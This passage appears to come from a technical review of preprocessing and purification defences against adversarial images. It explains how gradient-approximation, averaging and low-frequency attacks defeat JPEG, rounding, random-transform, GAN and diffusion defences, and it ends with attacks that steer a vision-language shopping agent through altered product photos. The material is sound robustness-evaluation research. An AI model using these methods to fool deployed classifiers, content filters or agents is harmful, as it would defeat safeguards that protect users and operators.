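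Next they trained new networks on transformed images and tested them on the adversarial images they had made for the original ResNet-50, a setting they call black-box. A ResNet-50 trained on quilted images kept 64–66% accuracy under all four attacks, against 70% on clean images. The best combination used cropping, total variation and quilting with a different network, Inception-v4, and kept 70–72% accuracy. Some of this accuracy may come from switching networks, because perturbations made for one network lose part of their effect on another.

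In a harder test, the attacker had the retrained networks but not the transformations. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression were weak in this setting. The table gives percentage accuracy for the other transformations at 0.06. It also includes ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on one-step adversarial images made for several networks.

| Attack | Cropping | Total variation | Quilting | Ensemble adversarial training |
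|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 | 80.3 |
| Fast gradient sign (one step) | 49.5 | 31.4 | 39.6 | 69.2 |
| Fast gradient sign (iterated) | 43.9 | 41.0 | 33.2 | 5.1 |
| DeepFool | 44.9 | 44.7 | 34.5 | 1.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41.1 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 22.2 |

The comparison favours the transformations because the attacks on the adversarially trained network used the gradient of the whole system, while the attacks on the other three defences used a gradient that left out the transformation. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this difference but also say their defences were up to 24 times as robust under DeepFool.

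Their Carlini–Wagner attack was also weaker than it could have been. It searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled the network, with no confidence margin, and then scaled it up to the required length. An attacker allowed a length of 0.06 would do better to search for the most damaging perturbation of that length.

### Three ways to lose a gradient

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows unavoidably from a defence's design, and describe three forms:

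- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence includes a step such as rounding that has no useful derivative, or because the arithmetic is unstable.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run, because the defence makes random choices. A gradient computed for one random crop may point the wrong way for the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps together. A hundred steps with a derivative of 0.8 multiply to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a hundred with a derivative of 1.2 multiply to about 80 million.

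Bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression and thermometer encoding shatter gradients. Random cropping makes gradients stochastic, and total variation minimisation and quilting do both. Long chains of computation occur mainly in defences that run a generative model or an optimisation loop on each image.

In all three forms, adversarial images can still exist and are just harder to find. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 whose proposers claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers' attacks circumvented six of these completely and one partially.

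### Getting a direction through a rounding step

Athalye and colleagues deal with shattered gradients using Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. In a gradient computation, the forward pass runs the image through the system to get the loss, and the backward pass works back from the loss to the pixels, multiplying derivatives. The method leaves the forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass it replaces the step that shatters the gradients with a similar function that has a usable derivative.

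For example, rounding to 3 bits turns every pixel value from 92 to 127 into 109, and every value from 128 to 163 into 146. A tiny change to a value of 124 therefore has no effect. The true derivative of the rounding step is zero there and everywhere else except at the boundaries, where it doesn't exist. The chain rule multiplies the classifier's gradient by this zero, so an ordinary gradient-based attack leaves the pixel unchanged.

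The attacker can still compute the classifier's gradient at the rounded value, 109. Suppose it is positive, so that a higher value would raise the loss. For the backward pass only, the attacker treats rounding as the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. The attack then raises the pixel to 125, 126 and 127, which all still round to 109. The next step takes the pixel to 128, which rounds to 146, so a total change of four levels in the pixel changes the classifier's input by 37.

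The identity's slope of 1 doesn't match the slope of the rounding function at any point, but it does match the average slope, because the rounded value rises from 0 to 255 as the pixel does. Some of the attacker's changes are wasted on pixels far from a rounding boundary, but a photograph has plenty of other pixels near a boundary.

In symbols, for any preprocessor whose output resembles its input,

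∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker transforms the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the transformed image and applies that gradient to the original. This also works for JPEG compression, because the compressed image looks like the original. The gradient is only approximate, so the attack often needs more steps than usual.

The forward pass must still include the real transformation. If the attacker used the identity in both passes, the attack would target the classifier without its preprocessor, as in a narrow grey-box attack. Raising the pixel from 124 to 127 would then look like progress, although the real system's output would not change. Athalye and colleagues report that replacing the transformation in both passes was many times less effective against thermometer encoding, and useless against another defence.

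The identity can't stand in for thermometer encoding, because the encoding turns one number into many. Athalye and colleagues replaced each digit with a ramp that is zero below its threshold k/l and rises with the pixel value above it:

τ̂ₖ(x) = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

Rounding every ramp up to a whole number gives back the thermometer code. (The published formula uses "floor", but rounding down would turn nearly every digit into 0.) Each ramp has a slope of 1 once the pixel passes its threshold, which is enough to give the attack a direction.

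### Accuracy once the attack includes the transformation

Athalye and colleagues tested the transformations of Guo and colleagues on an Inception-v3 network, using 1,000 random ImageNet images. They first reproduced the earlier finding that the strongest transformations kept more than 60% accuracy at a normalised distance of 0.01. They then chose a random wrong label for each image and made the network return that label every time. Accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest defence, at the smallest perturbation limit that Guo and colleagues had considered.

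The printed figures for that budget disagree. The summary table lists an ℓ2 distance of 0.005, but the text gives a root-mean-square change of 0.05 and a normalised distance of 0.01. The normalised distance is the root-mean-square change divided by the image's own root-mean-square value, which is at most 1, so a change of 0.05 can't give a normalised distance below 0.05. A change of 0.005 to an image with a root-mean-square value of 0.5 gives 0.01. The 0.05 is probably a misprint for 0.005, which would mean the attack needed changes of only about 1.3 levels out of 255.

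Different transformations required different amounts of work:

| Transformation | Approximate the backward pass | Average over random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction | Yes | No |
| JPEG compression | Yes | No |
| Cropping and rescaling | No | Yes |
| Total variation minimisation | Yes | Yes |
| Image quilting | Yes | Yes |

Against total variation and quilting, the attack had to both approximate the gradient and average it over several draws, because a gradient computed for one random choice of pixels or patches is a poor guide to the next. JPEG had not required the averaging, but the outcome was the same. Guo and colleagues had correctly predicted that a median filter would be a weak defence because an attacker can compute gradients through it. They underestimated how well a rough substitute for the gradient would work against random, non-differentiable transformations.

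Buckman and colleagues, who proposed thermometer encoding, did try an attack suited to the defence. Ordinary gradient descent can't run on discrete digits, so they built a version of projected gradient descent that searches over the codes. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, a thermometer-encoded network had 50% accuracy under this attack, and one that also had adversarial training had 80%. The table compares these results with those of the later attack.

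| Defence (CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 0.031) | Accuracy in the proposers' tests | Accuracy found by Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Adversarial training alone | 46% | 47% |

Without adversarial training, the encoded network's accuracy fell to 1% at half the budget (0.015). Athalye and colleagues found no measurable improvement over an ordinary network.

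The middle row is more surprising, because adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the network less robust than adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the attack used to generate the training images. Adversarial training prepares a network for the attack used in training, and the search over codes was comparatively weak, so the network never learned to withstand a strong one. The proposers' own results included a warning sign, since images made for a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the supposedly stronger white-box attack did.

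The 0% for the ImageNet transformations and the 47% for adversarial training are not directly comparable, because the datasets, norms and classifiers differ and ImageNet is much harder to defend. Within CIFAR-10, however, the same group of attackers measured both 0% and 47% under the same budget.

Attackers can also get past thermometer encoding without approximating its gradient. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) describes an attack that trains substitute networks and crafts adversarial images on them, so it does not need to differentiate the encoding.

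### Feature squeezing and combinations of weak defences

Xu and colleagues did not propose rounding as a defence on its own, and they give an example to explain why. If a system rounds every pixel to black or white, an attacker can set each pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. A person sees a plain grey square, but the classifier receives whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose.

Feature squeezing uses rounding and smoothing to detect attacks. It classifies the original image and several "squeezed" copies, for example one rounded to fewer bits and one passed through a median filter. For each copy, it adds up the absolute differences between the copy's class probabilities and the original's, which gives a score from 0 to 2. It rejects the image if the largest score exceeds a threshold. The squeezers complement each other because rounding removes small changes to many pixels, while a median filter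 removes large changes to a few.

Against eleven attacks not designed to evade the detector, it caught an average of 98% of successful adversarial images on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with false alarms on around 5% of clean images. Detection rates varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every successful image from four of the six Carlini–Wagner attacks but only 21% of those from the one-step gradient sign attack.

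Two groups then bypassed it. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) designed attacks for the individual squeezers and for an early version of the combined detector. They made the median filter part of the network and computed gradients through it. For rounding, they ran the attack on the network without rounding, but checked after every step whether the rounded image fooled the network. They repeated this from many random starting points and kept the smallest perturbation that worked. The attacks succeeded on every image, and the table gives the mean ℓ2 distance.

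| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding (1 bit for MNIST, 3 bits for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median filter, 2 × 2 | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The CIFAR-10 figure for rounding, 0.945, must be too high. To get past the combined detector, an image has to produce nearly the same wrong answer with and without rounding, so almost any image that fools the detector also fools rounding alone. The attack on the detector needed a perturbation of only 0.601, so a better search against rounding alone should have found one at least that small. 3-bit colour therefore probably increases the required perturbation on CIFAR-10 less than threefold, not fourfold as in the table. Even 0.945 is a small perturbation. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each colour value by about four levels, while 0.601 changes each by about three.

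Rounding had more effect on MNIST. To change a black pixel after 1-bit rounding, the attacker has to raise it by about half the brightness range, and a distance of 3.86 allows this for roughly 60 of the 784 pixels. He et al. describe such distortions as very small, but that many grey pixels on a black background would be easy to see. Rounding is better described as making MNIST attacks more conspicuous without preventing them.

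In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) ran standard attacks that made no use of the detector, but raised the margin κ to produce more confident misclassifications. Xu and colleagues had tested Carlini–Wagner images with κ at 10. Sharma and Chen's results below are for 100 CIFAR-10 images, with any wrong label counted as a success.

| Margin κ | Images that got past the detector | Mean ℓ2 distance |
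|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0.274 |
| 30 | 78% | 0.712 |
| 50 | 96% | 1.416 |
| 70 | 100% | 2.827 |

A confident perturbation still works after a mild transformation has weakened it, so the model gives the same wrong answer for the original and squeezed copies, and the detector finds no disagreement. Such perturbations distort the image more. At κ = 50 the average change equals about 6.5 levels per colour value, twice what He and colleagues needed when they took the detector into account, although the two detectors used different settings. On MNIST, Sharma and Chen raised the success rate of the same attack from 0% to 87%, and an iterated gradient sign attack succeeded on every image only by distorting the digits badly.

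He and colleagues also tested whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They used three independent detectors on CIFAR-10 and rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. The mean ℓ2 distance needed to fool the network rose from 0.11 without the detectors to 0.18 with all three. That is 60% more, but it is still an average change of less than one level per colour value. Combining the detectors helped little because they missed many of the same images. Of the images made to evade one detector, a network trained to separate clean from adversarial images, 96% also evaded another.

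They also attacked a defence that combines a general classifier with specialist classifiers, each trained on a subset of the classes. On MNIST, fooling all the classifiers together took 81% more distortion than fooling a single network. Combining defences made attacks harder in both cases, but by far less than one would expect if an attacker had to solve a separate problem for each part. The attack included every part in one objective and followed its gradient.

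### Why YUV and squaring need no approximation

All these workarounds address steps without a useful derivative. Conversion to YUV and squaring both have exact ones. If L is the loss and u = Ax is the converted pixel, the gradient for the original RGB pixel is

∇ₓL = Aᵀ ∇ᵤL

and if the classifier receives squared values s = x², it is

∇ₓL = 2x ⊙ ∇ₛL

Software for training neural networks computes both automatically if the attacker includes the conversion as the first layer. The attacker doesn't need to approximate anything or average over randomness.

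A median filter, for example, passes the gradient within each window to the pixel that supplied the median and gives the others zero. Attackers can use this gradient, and He and colleagues needed no more distortion to attack CIFAR-10 images through the filter (0.205) than to attack the undefended network (0.214). On MNIST, a 5 × 5 filter even made the attack easier, lowering the mean distance from 1.38 to 0.61.

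A network retrained on YUV images could still be more robust than an RGB one. An exact gradient only makes it harder to blame a failed attack on gradient masking by the conversion. A standard PGD attack on the RGB image would be a reasonable first test. If the system rounds the YUV values to whole numbers, the attacker can treat that rounding as the identity, as with 3-bit colour. The approximation is much closer here because the steps are only one level apart.

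### How the defenders replied

The attacks refute Guo and colleagues' argument that randomness and non-differentiability would make quilting and total variation hard to circumvent. They don't invalidate the grey-box figures, because Guo and colleagues tested only attackers who lacked the transformation. The attacks could be criticised for assuming too much knowledge. Guo and colleagues told Athalye and colleagues that quilting may be stronger against an adversary without complete information about the exact process. This is plausible, since an attacker without the patch library can't reproduce the forward pass exactly. But Guo and colleagues had set out to find defences that stay effective when the adversary has information about them.

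Xu and colleagues were more cautious. They said robustness against adaptive attackers needed further investigation and claimed only that feature squeezing "considerably complicates" an adaptive attack. The larger distances on MNIST support this claim, but on CIFAR-10 the increase was only a few brightness levels.

The new attacks are slower, because they take more steps and may have to average over many draws. Athalye and colleagues argue that this slowdown does not make a defence more robust, even if generating an adversarial image takes ten seconds instead of one.

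The most constructive reply is to combine a transformation with adversarial training, which Guo and colleagues left to future work. With thermometer encoding, the combination did worse than adversarial training alone. Xu and colleagues had better results on MNIST. They put a 1-bit rounding step in front of a network adversarially trained using PGD with a budget of 0.3, then attacked it with a budget of 0.4. Accuracy was 14.8% for the adversarially trained network alone, 87.6% for rounding with an ordinary network, and 94.2% for the two together.

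The attacker in that experiment did not know about the rounding, so an adaptive attack would probably lower the last two figures. It could not remove the whole benefit, because a black pixel raised by 0.4 still rounds to black. Rounding protects black and white pixels until the perturbation budget reaches about 0.5.

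## Random and generative preprocessing tested by adaptive attackers

Unlike JPEG compression and rounding, some preprocessors choose a crop, rotation or noise pattern at random each time they run. Others reconstruct the image before classification using a generative model that has learned what natural images look like. Many of these generative preprocessors are also random, and some are so slow that researchers simplified early tests.

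### Averaging gradients over random draws

Suppose a defence applies a transformation t to the image x, drawing t at random each time it runs, so that the classifier's output is f(t(x)). An attacker who follows the gradient for a single draw can produce a perturbation that works only for that draw.

However, *Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that the average output over all draws, F(x) = E[f(t(x))], is an ordinary deterministic classifier. Athalye and colleagues attack this average with a method called expectation over transformation, which relies on the identity

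∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker estimates this gradient by averaging over k sampled transformations, t₁ to tₖ, and draws new samples at every step.

Suppose that raising a pixel by one level increases the loss by 1 under 60% of the draws and lowers it by 1 under the other 40%. The average gradient is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so the attacker should raise the pixel. A single draw gives the right sign 60% of the time, an average of 25 draws about 85% of the time, and an average of 101 draws about 98% of the time. The number of draws the attacker needs depends on how much the gradients vary from draw to draw, and not directly on how many transformations the program can choose from.

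Taking many small steps has a similar effect. An attacker who uses one draw per step and takes 100 steps of 0.2 levels will raise this pixel about 60 times and lower it about 40 times, for a net rise of about four levels.

### Random resizing and padding

In 2018, Xie and colleagues proposed one of the simplest random defences. It enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then places it at a random position on a black 331 × 331 background. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position.

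Xie and colleagues' strongest attack optimised the perturbation over a small, fixed set of these combinations, and they considered a larger set "computationally impossible". The network still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack. Athalye and colleagues explain that the attack had overfitted to its fixed set. When they instead drew new combinations at every step, accuracy fell to 0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten runs.

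Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that attackers hadn't needed to average gradients over random draws. The earlier attack on random resizing used 1,000 steps with 30 draws each, or 30,000 gradient computations per image. An ordinary attack with 200 steps and one draw per step also succeeded on every image. Against the random transformations of Guo and colleagues, a single-draw attack with 1,000 steps succeeded 99% of the time.

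Averaging does help when there is more randomness. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, half the brightness range, and tried to make the network return a chosen wrong label. With 1,000 gradient computations per image, the attack succeeded 40.3% of the time when it averaged gradients over ten noise draws at each of 100 steps, and 34.8% of the time when it took 1,000 steps with one draw each.

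### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Raff and colleagues (2019) tried to make preprocessing too varied for an attacker to handle. Their defence, the Barrage of Random Transforms, picks several transformations from a large pool, gives each a random strength and applies them in random order. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that choosing k transformations from n in order gives n!/(n − k)! sequences. Choosing 10 from a pool of 26 gives about 19 trillion, before counting the random strengths.

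The pool includes noise, blurring, JPEG compression, swirling and several colour operations. Four of these convert the image to HSV, LAB, XYZ or YUV, add random noise there and convert it back. For YUV, the algebra is short. If A is the conversion matrix and n is the noise, the result is

A⁻¹(Ax + n) = x + A⁻¹n

Converting the image to YUV and back cancels out, leaving the original image plus tinted noise. Unless values hit the limits of the allowed range, the gradient passes through this step unchanged, so the YUV step protects no more than adding the same tinted noise directly in RGB.

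Raff and colleagues tested against informed attackers. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), their tests combined averaging over random draws with an approximate backward pass. They reported robust accuracy up to 24 times that of earlier defences on ImageNet. This ratio is hard to interpret without the baseline, since 24 times 1% is only 24%.

The weakness was in how they approximated the gradients. They trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and used that network's gradient for most steps, even when the real transformation had an exact one. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt the defence, because the original code was not public, and compared several ways of computing the gradient. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255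 and ten transformations per image. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Gradient used by the attack | Full pool | Only transformations with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| Mostly imitation networks | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Identity for every step | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact wherever possible | 25.2 | 26.1 |

The imitation networks did worse than assuming that every transformation leaves the image unchanged. One reason is that each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, but enlarging a crop to full size can move parts of a 224 × 224 image much further. The attack also chains ten of these networks, so one bad approximation can spoil the whole gradient.

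Even 25% is probably too high, because Sitawarin and colleagues later developed a much stronger attack. They first built their own version of the defence from 33 transformations, including a random gamma curve, which is the same as squaring when the power is 2. They replaced steps that had no useful gradient with smooth versions. Rounding, for example, became round(x) + (x − round(x))³, which turns 2.4 into 2.064 and has a nonzero slope almost everywhere. They handled the jumps in hue when converting to HSV the same way. They then searched automatically for the settings that made the defence most robust.

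| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (budget 8/255) | Accuracy on Imagenette (budget 16/255) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with averaging | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| PGD with averaging | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Improved attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, did badly because it usually stops once an image has fooled the classifier. Against a random defence, a single success may be due to chance.

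Unlike PGD with averaging, the improved attack averages the classifier's raw scores across draws before computing the loss, which makes the gradients vary less. It also gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's skip connections, the shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, and uses momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next and so averages over time. Accuracy on Imagenette fell only to 23% with momentum but without the new loss, and to 51% with the new loss and skip-connection weighting but without momentum. Keeping the order of transformations the same across all the draws in a step was enough on its own to cut accuracy under ordinary averaging from 70.8% to 51.4%.

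Sitawarin and colleagues then combined their defence with adversarial training. Robust accuracy on Imagenette rose only to 8.7%, compared with 37.1% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training without random transformations. On CIFAR-10, the combination reached 41.3%, compared with 45.3% for adversarial training alone. The attack needed more than 1,000 steps before its success levelled off, but the researchers could run only 50 steps per image during training. So the randomness made it harder to generate good training examples, much as thermometer encoding had done.

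### Training for invariance removes the protection

A classifier that has never seen swirled or noisy images makes many mistakes on them, so researchers who propose random defences usually train it on transformed images. Gao and colleagues argue that this training undermines the defence. If the classifier f becomes perfectly invariant to the random transformation t, then f(t(x)) = f(x) for every draw of t, and attacking the defended system is the same as attacking the classifier alone.

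They illustrate this with points on a line. One class is centred at −1 and the other at +1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the best classifier cuts the line at 0. An attacker can move each point by up to ε. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ to each point, where the mean represents how real transformations shift the appearance of images. Retraining moves the cut from 0 to 1 to match. The system can then classify many noisy copies of each point and take a majority vote. With enough copies, the noise averages out and the vote gives the same decisions as the original classifier.

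Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correctly classified points that stay correct under attack. With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, their formulas give the percentages in the third column. The last column gives the share of all points that the system classifies correctly under attack.

| System | Clean accuracy | Correct points that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84 | 82 | 69 |
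| Noise, no retraining | 71 | 86 | 61 |
| Noise, retrained | 76 | 84 | 64 |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84 | 82 | 69 |

Noise at first improves robustness as Gao and colleagues measure it, by survival rate, but the gain disappears as the classifier adapts. Robust accuracy over all the points never rises above the undefended 69%. The survival rate improves only because noise causes the system to misclassify many vulnerable points before the attack begins.

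They found the same trade-off in real networks. On Imagenette, they applied up to six transformations from the barrage to a network before and after fine-tuning it on them. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90%, and the attacks then succeeded almost every time. Gaussian noise also protected the network less after fine-tuning, though the change was smaller.

The formal proof covers only the example with points on a line. Real networks never become perfectly invariant, so they may keep some protection. The experiments also used at most six transformations, whereas Raff and colleagues used up to 25. But the argument explains why adding more randomness is unlikely to solve the problem, since a more disruptive transformation requires more retraining to keep the classifier useful.

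Randomised smoothing is an exception. It classifies many copies of an image with Gaussian noise added, takes a majority vote and uses the size of the majority to prove that no perturbation below a certain length can change the answer. Gao and colleagues accept that these guarantees hold, because the guarantees don't depend on the attacker failing to find a gradient. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their attacks that adding randomness to a defence rarely helps without a principled reason.

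### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, both from 2018, are based on the idea that adversarial images have low probability under a model of natural images. Both use purification, which means replacing the input with a similar but more probable image and classifying that instead.

PixelDefend uses a model that predicts an image one pixel at a time from the pixels before it. For each pixel, it picks the most probable value within a small distance of the original. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031 with an ordinary classifier. It dismissed attacks that backpropagate through the whole system because this took a lot of computation and the gradients vanished over the long chain of predictions.

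Athalye and colleagues avoided the chain by treating PixelDefend as the identity in the backward pass. This works well because PixelDefend can change each pixel only slightly. Accuracy fell to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

Defense-GAN uses a generator G that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. For each input x, it searches for the z that makes G(z) closest to x, then classifies G(z). Any perturbation that the generator can't produce should disappear. The Defense-GAN paper reported that even an attack with no size limit fooled the strongest version on fewer than 5% of MNIST digits. This low success rate should have been a warning about the evaluation, since an unlimited attack could replace the whole digit.

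Athalye and colleagues tested the idea by looking for adversarial images that the generator can produce. They searched directly over z to minimise

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is small when the classifier gives a wrong answer. They found such an image every time, at an average distance of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave these images unchanged and misclassify them.

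In practice, though, Defense-GAN's search often misses the closest z, and this changed the adversarial images enough to stop them from working. Athalye and colleagues therefore had to use an approximate backward pass, which succeeded only 45% of the time, leaving 55% accuracy at a distance of about 0.005. The remaining robustness comes from the imperfect search rather than the idea behind the defence. This robustness applies only to MNIST, which is much easier to defend than colour photographs, and a better attack might reduce it further.

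### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images one step at a time, produce much better images than the models in PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. In 2022, Nie and colleagues used one in a defence called DiffPure, which adds enough Gaussian noise to mask the adversarial perturbation and then uses the diffusion model to reconstruct a clean image.

Noise hides fine perturbations much more effectively than smooth ones. If the noise has a standard deviation of 25 levels and the attacker may change each value by 8, the noise hides the change at a single pixel. But if the attacker shifts a whole 16 × 16 block by 8 levels, the shift is easy to detect, because the noise averaged over the block's 256 pixels has a standard deviation of only about 1.6 levels. The diffusion model can't just discard smooth patterns like this, because real pictures contain many of them.

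*DiffAttack* (2023) describes three obstacles to testing a defence that purifies images with a diffusion model. The gradients can vanish or explode over the many denoising steps, each run is random, and storing every intermediate result for the backward pass takes too much memory. *DiffAttack* saves memory by dividing the calculation into segments and handling them one at a time.

A test needs less computation if it treats the purifier as the identity function in the backward pass, as the attack on PixelDefend did. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images, whereas JPEG compression and blurring change them little. The identity is therefore a poor approximation of a diffusion purifier, and a test that uses it will overestimate the defence's robustness.

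*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) lists CIFAR-10 results for DiffPure that show how much they depend on the attack. The first two attacks in its table use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Attack | DiffPure's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Approximate backward pass with averaging | 81.4% |
| PGD through the purifier with averaging | 51.3% |
| DiffBreak's low-frequency attack | 0.0% |

In the same comparison, three adversarially trained networks, the usual baseline, kept 65% to 66% accuracy under PGD, so DiffPure did worse than they did. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also cites a re-evaluation in which diffusion purification had a robust accuracy of 45.83%.

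The 0% result is consistent with the 51.3% because the low-frequency attack has no ℓ∞ limit. The attack makes smooth changes and uses a computed measure of perceived similarity to keep them inconspicuous. Its success does refute the broader claim that purification returns any subtly altered image to a natural one. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), who developed the attack, argue in *DiffBreak* that gradient attacks on a purification system effectively target the diffusion model, causing the purifier itself to produce adversarial images.

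The usual practice of purifying each adversarial image only once has also been criticised. If an image fools the system on 20% of runs, a single test will usually count it as a failed attack, but an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) concludes that randomness can make a defence more vulnerable to persistent attackers. This matters most where one success is enough, such as getting a banned picture past a filter, and less if the system purifies several copies and takes a vote.

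Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that averaging can also weaken an attack. In the example above, where 60% of draws favour raising a pixel and 40% favour lowering it, the average gradient is only 0.2. An attacker willing to fool only the 60% can ignore the other draws and follow a gradient of 1. *DiffHammer* therefore concentrates on the draws that are easiest to fool.

Newer purifiers adjust the image through repeated optimisation. TARO, by Wesego and Rooshenas, adds different amounts of noise to copies of the image and denoises each copy. Heavier noise removes more of the perturbation but also more of the image's detail. TARO combines the results into a target, moves the image towards it and repeats the process. In the main PGD test, a version with three noise levels kept accuracy at 88.6%.

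That attack used a one-step approximation of the gradient through the purifier. When Wesego and Rooshenas used AutoAttack with gradients through the whole purification process, the accuracy of the version with two noise levels fell from 88.3% to 71.1%. They tested only 128 images, so the second figure has a margin of error of about eight points and isn't clearly better than adversarial training. Another version, which adds a model trained to recognise adversarial perturbations, had 87.5% accuracy in this test.

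The version with the perturbation model also kept 90.1% accuracy under the low-frequency attack, on 64 images. This is encouraging but slightly suspicious, because an attack with no ℓ∞ limit should be able to fool almost any classifier if it can change the picture enough. Either the similarity measure restrained the attack or the search got stuck. Wesego and Rooshenas checked one possible cause of masking, a point where TARO deliberately blocks gradients. Removing the block lowered accuracy by less than two points.

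All the results for TARO come from its proposers. DiffPure's accuracy also exceeded 80% until attackers computed better gradients, so TARO's figures near 90% need an independent test before anyone relies on them.

### Combining several resolutions

In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan give the network several copies of each image at different resolutions, with random shifts and noise, an idea inspired by the small, constant movements of the human eye. The network receives all the copies at once, stacked as extra colour channels.

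Reducing the resolution, like blurring, removes fine perturbations but not smooth ones, so the attacker has to make larger-scale changes, which are more likely to look like something recognisable.

The defence also uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan noticed that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the network's earlier layers often still contain dog-like features. They trained classifiers on several layers and combined their predictions using a rule that limits the influence of any single layer. They reported robustness close to or above the best published results, with a small fraction of the computation that adversarial training requires.

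Later in 2024, Zhang, Schlarmann, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues found that the randomness and the combination rule were masking the gradients. Their adaptive attack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, reduced accuracy from 62% to below 15% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to below 15% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had another reason to believe in their defence. Perturbations made against it looked to people like the attacker's target class, which suggested that the network used features similar to those people use. The later attack shows that a network can have this property and still be easy to fool.

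### Preprocessing for models that take images and text

Vision-language models answer questions about images or act on what they see, for example by choosing a product on a web page. Anyone who supplies a picture for the page can try to influence that choice. Preprocessing is an attractive defence because retraining a model this large is expensive.

In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested several preprocessors on a simulated shop. The model Qwen3-VL-8B received a page with five products and had to pick the requested one. To make the model choose a wrong product, the attacker changed each colour value in that product's photo by up to 64/255. This limit is eight times the usual one and the changes are clearly visible, but the photo covers only about 6% of the page, and people could still recognise the products.

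The adaptive attack started from a perturbation made without the defence, then refined it through the defence for 60 steps. It used an approximate backward pass for JPEG and averaged two draws per step for random defences. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on 60 pages. Only the last column is evidence of robustness against an informed attacker.

| Preprocessor | Attacker unaware of it | Adaptive attacker |
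|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Gaussian noise, 16 levels | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| Diffusion, same noise everywhere | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| Diffusion, extra noise in important regions | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| Diffusion, as above with more noise elsewhere | 89.2 | 80.8 |

JPEG compression and Gaussian noise lost most of their apparent protection, as JPEG had on ordinary classifiers. Lin and colleagues also cite an earlier test on Qwen3-VL, where JPEG at quality 75 cut an attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%. Optimising the attack through the compression raised the success rate back up to 53.3%.

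The diffusion purifiers did much better, but the adaptive attack on them was fairly weak. It used only two draws per step, which gives a noisy gradient, and Lin and colleagues describe the resulting accuracies as upper bounds. The 80.8% is particularly hard to interpret. More noise may hide more of the perturbation, but it also makes the gradients vary more, so a two-draw attack will do worse even if adversarial images are just as common. Sitawarin and colleagues found a gap of 64 percentage points between ordinary averaging and their improved attack on a random defence. Repeating the shop experiment with more draws, more steps and momentum would show how far the 80.8% falls under a stronger attack.

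## Tests against attackers with limited knowledge

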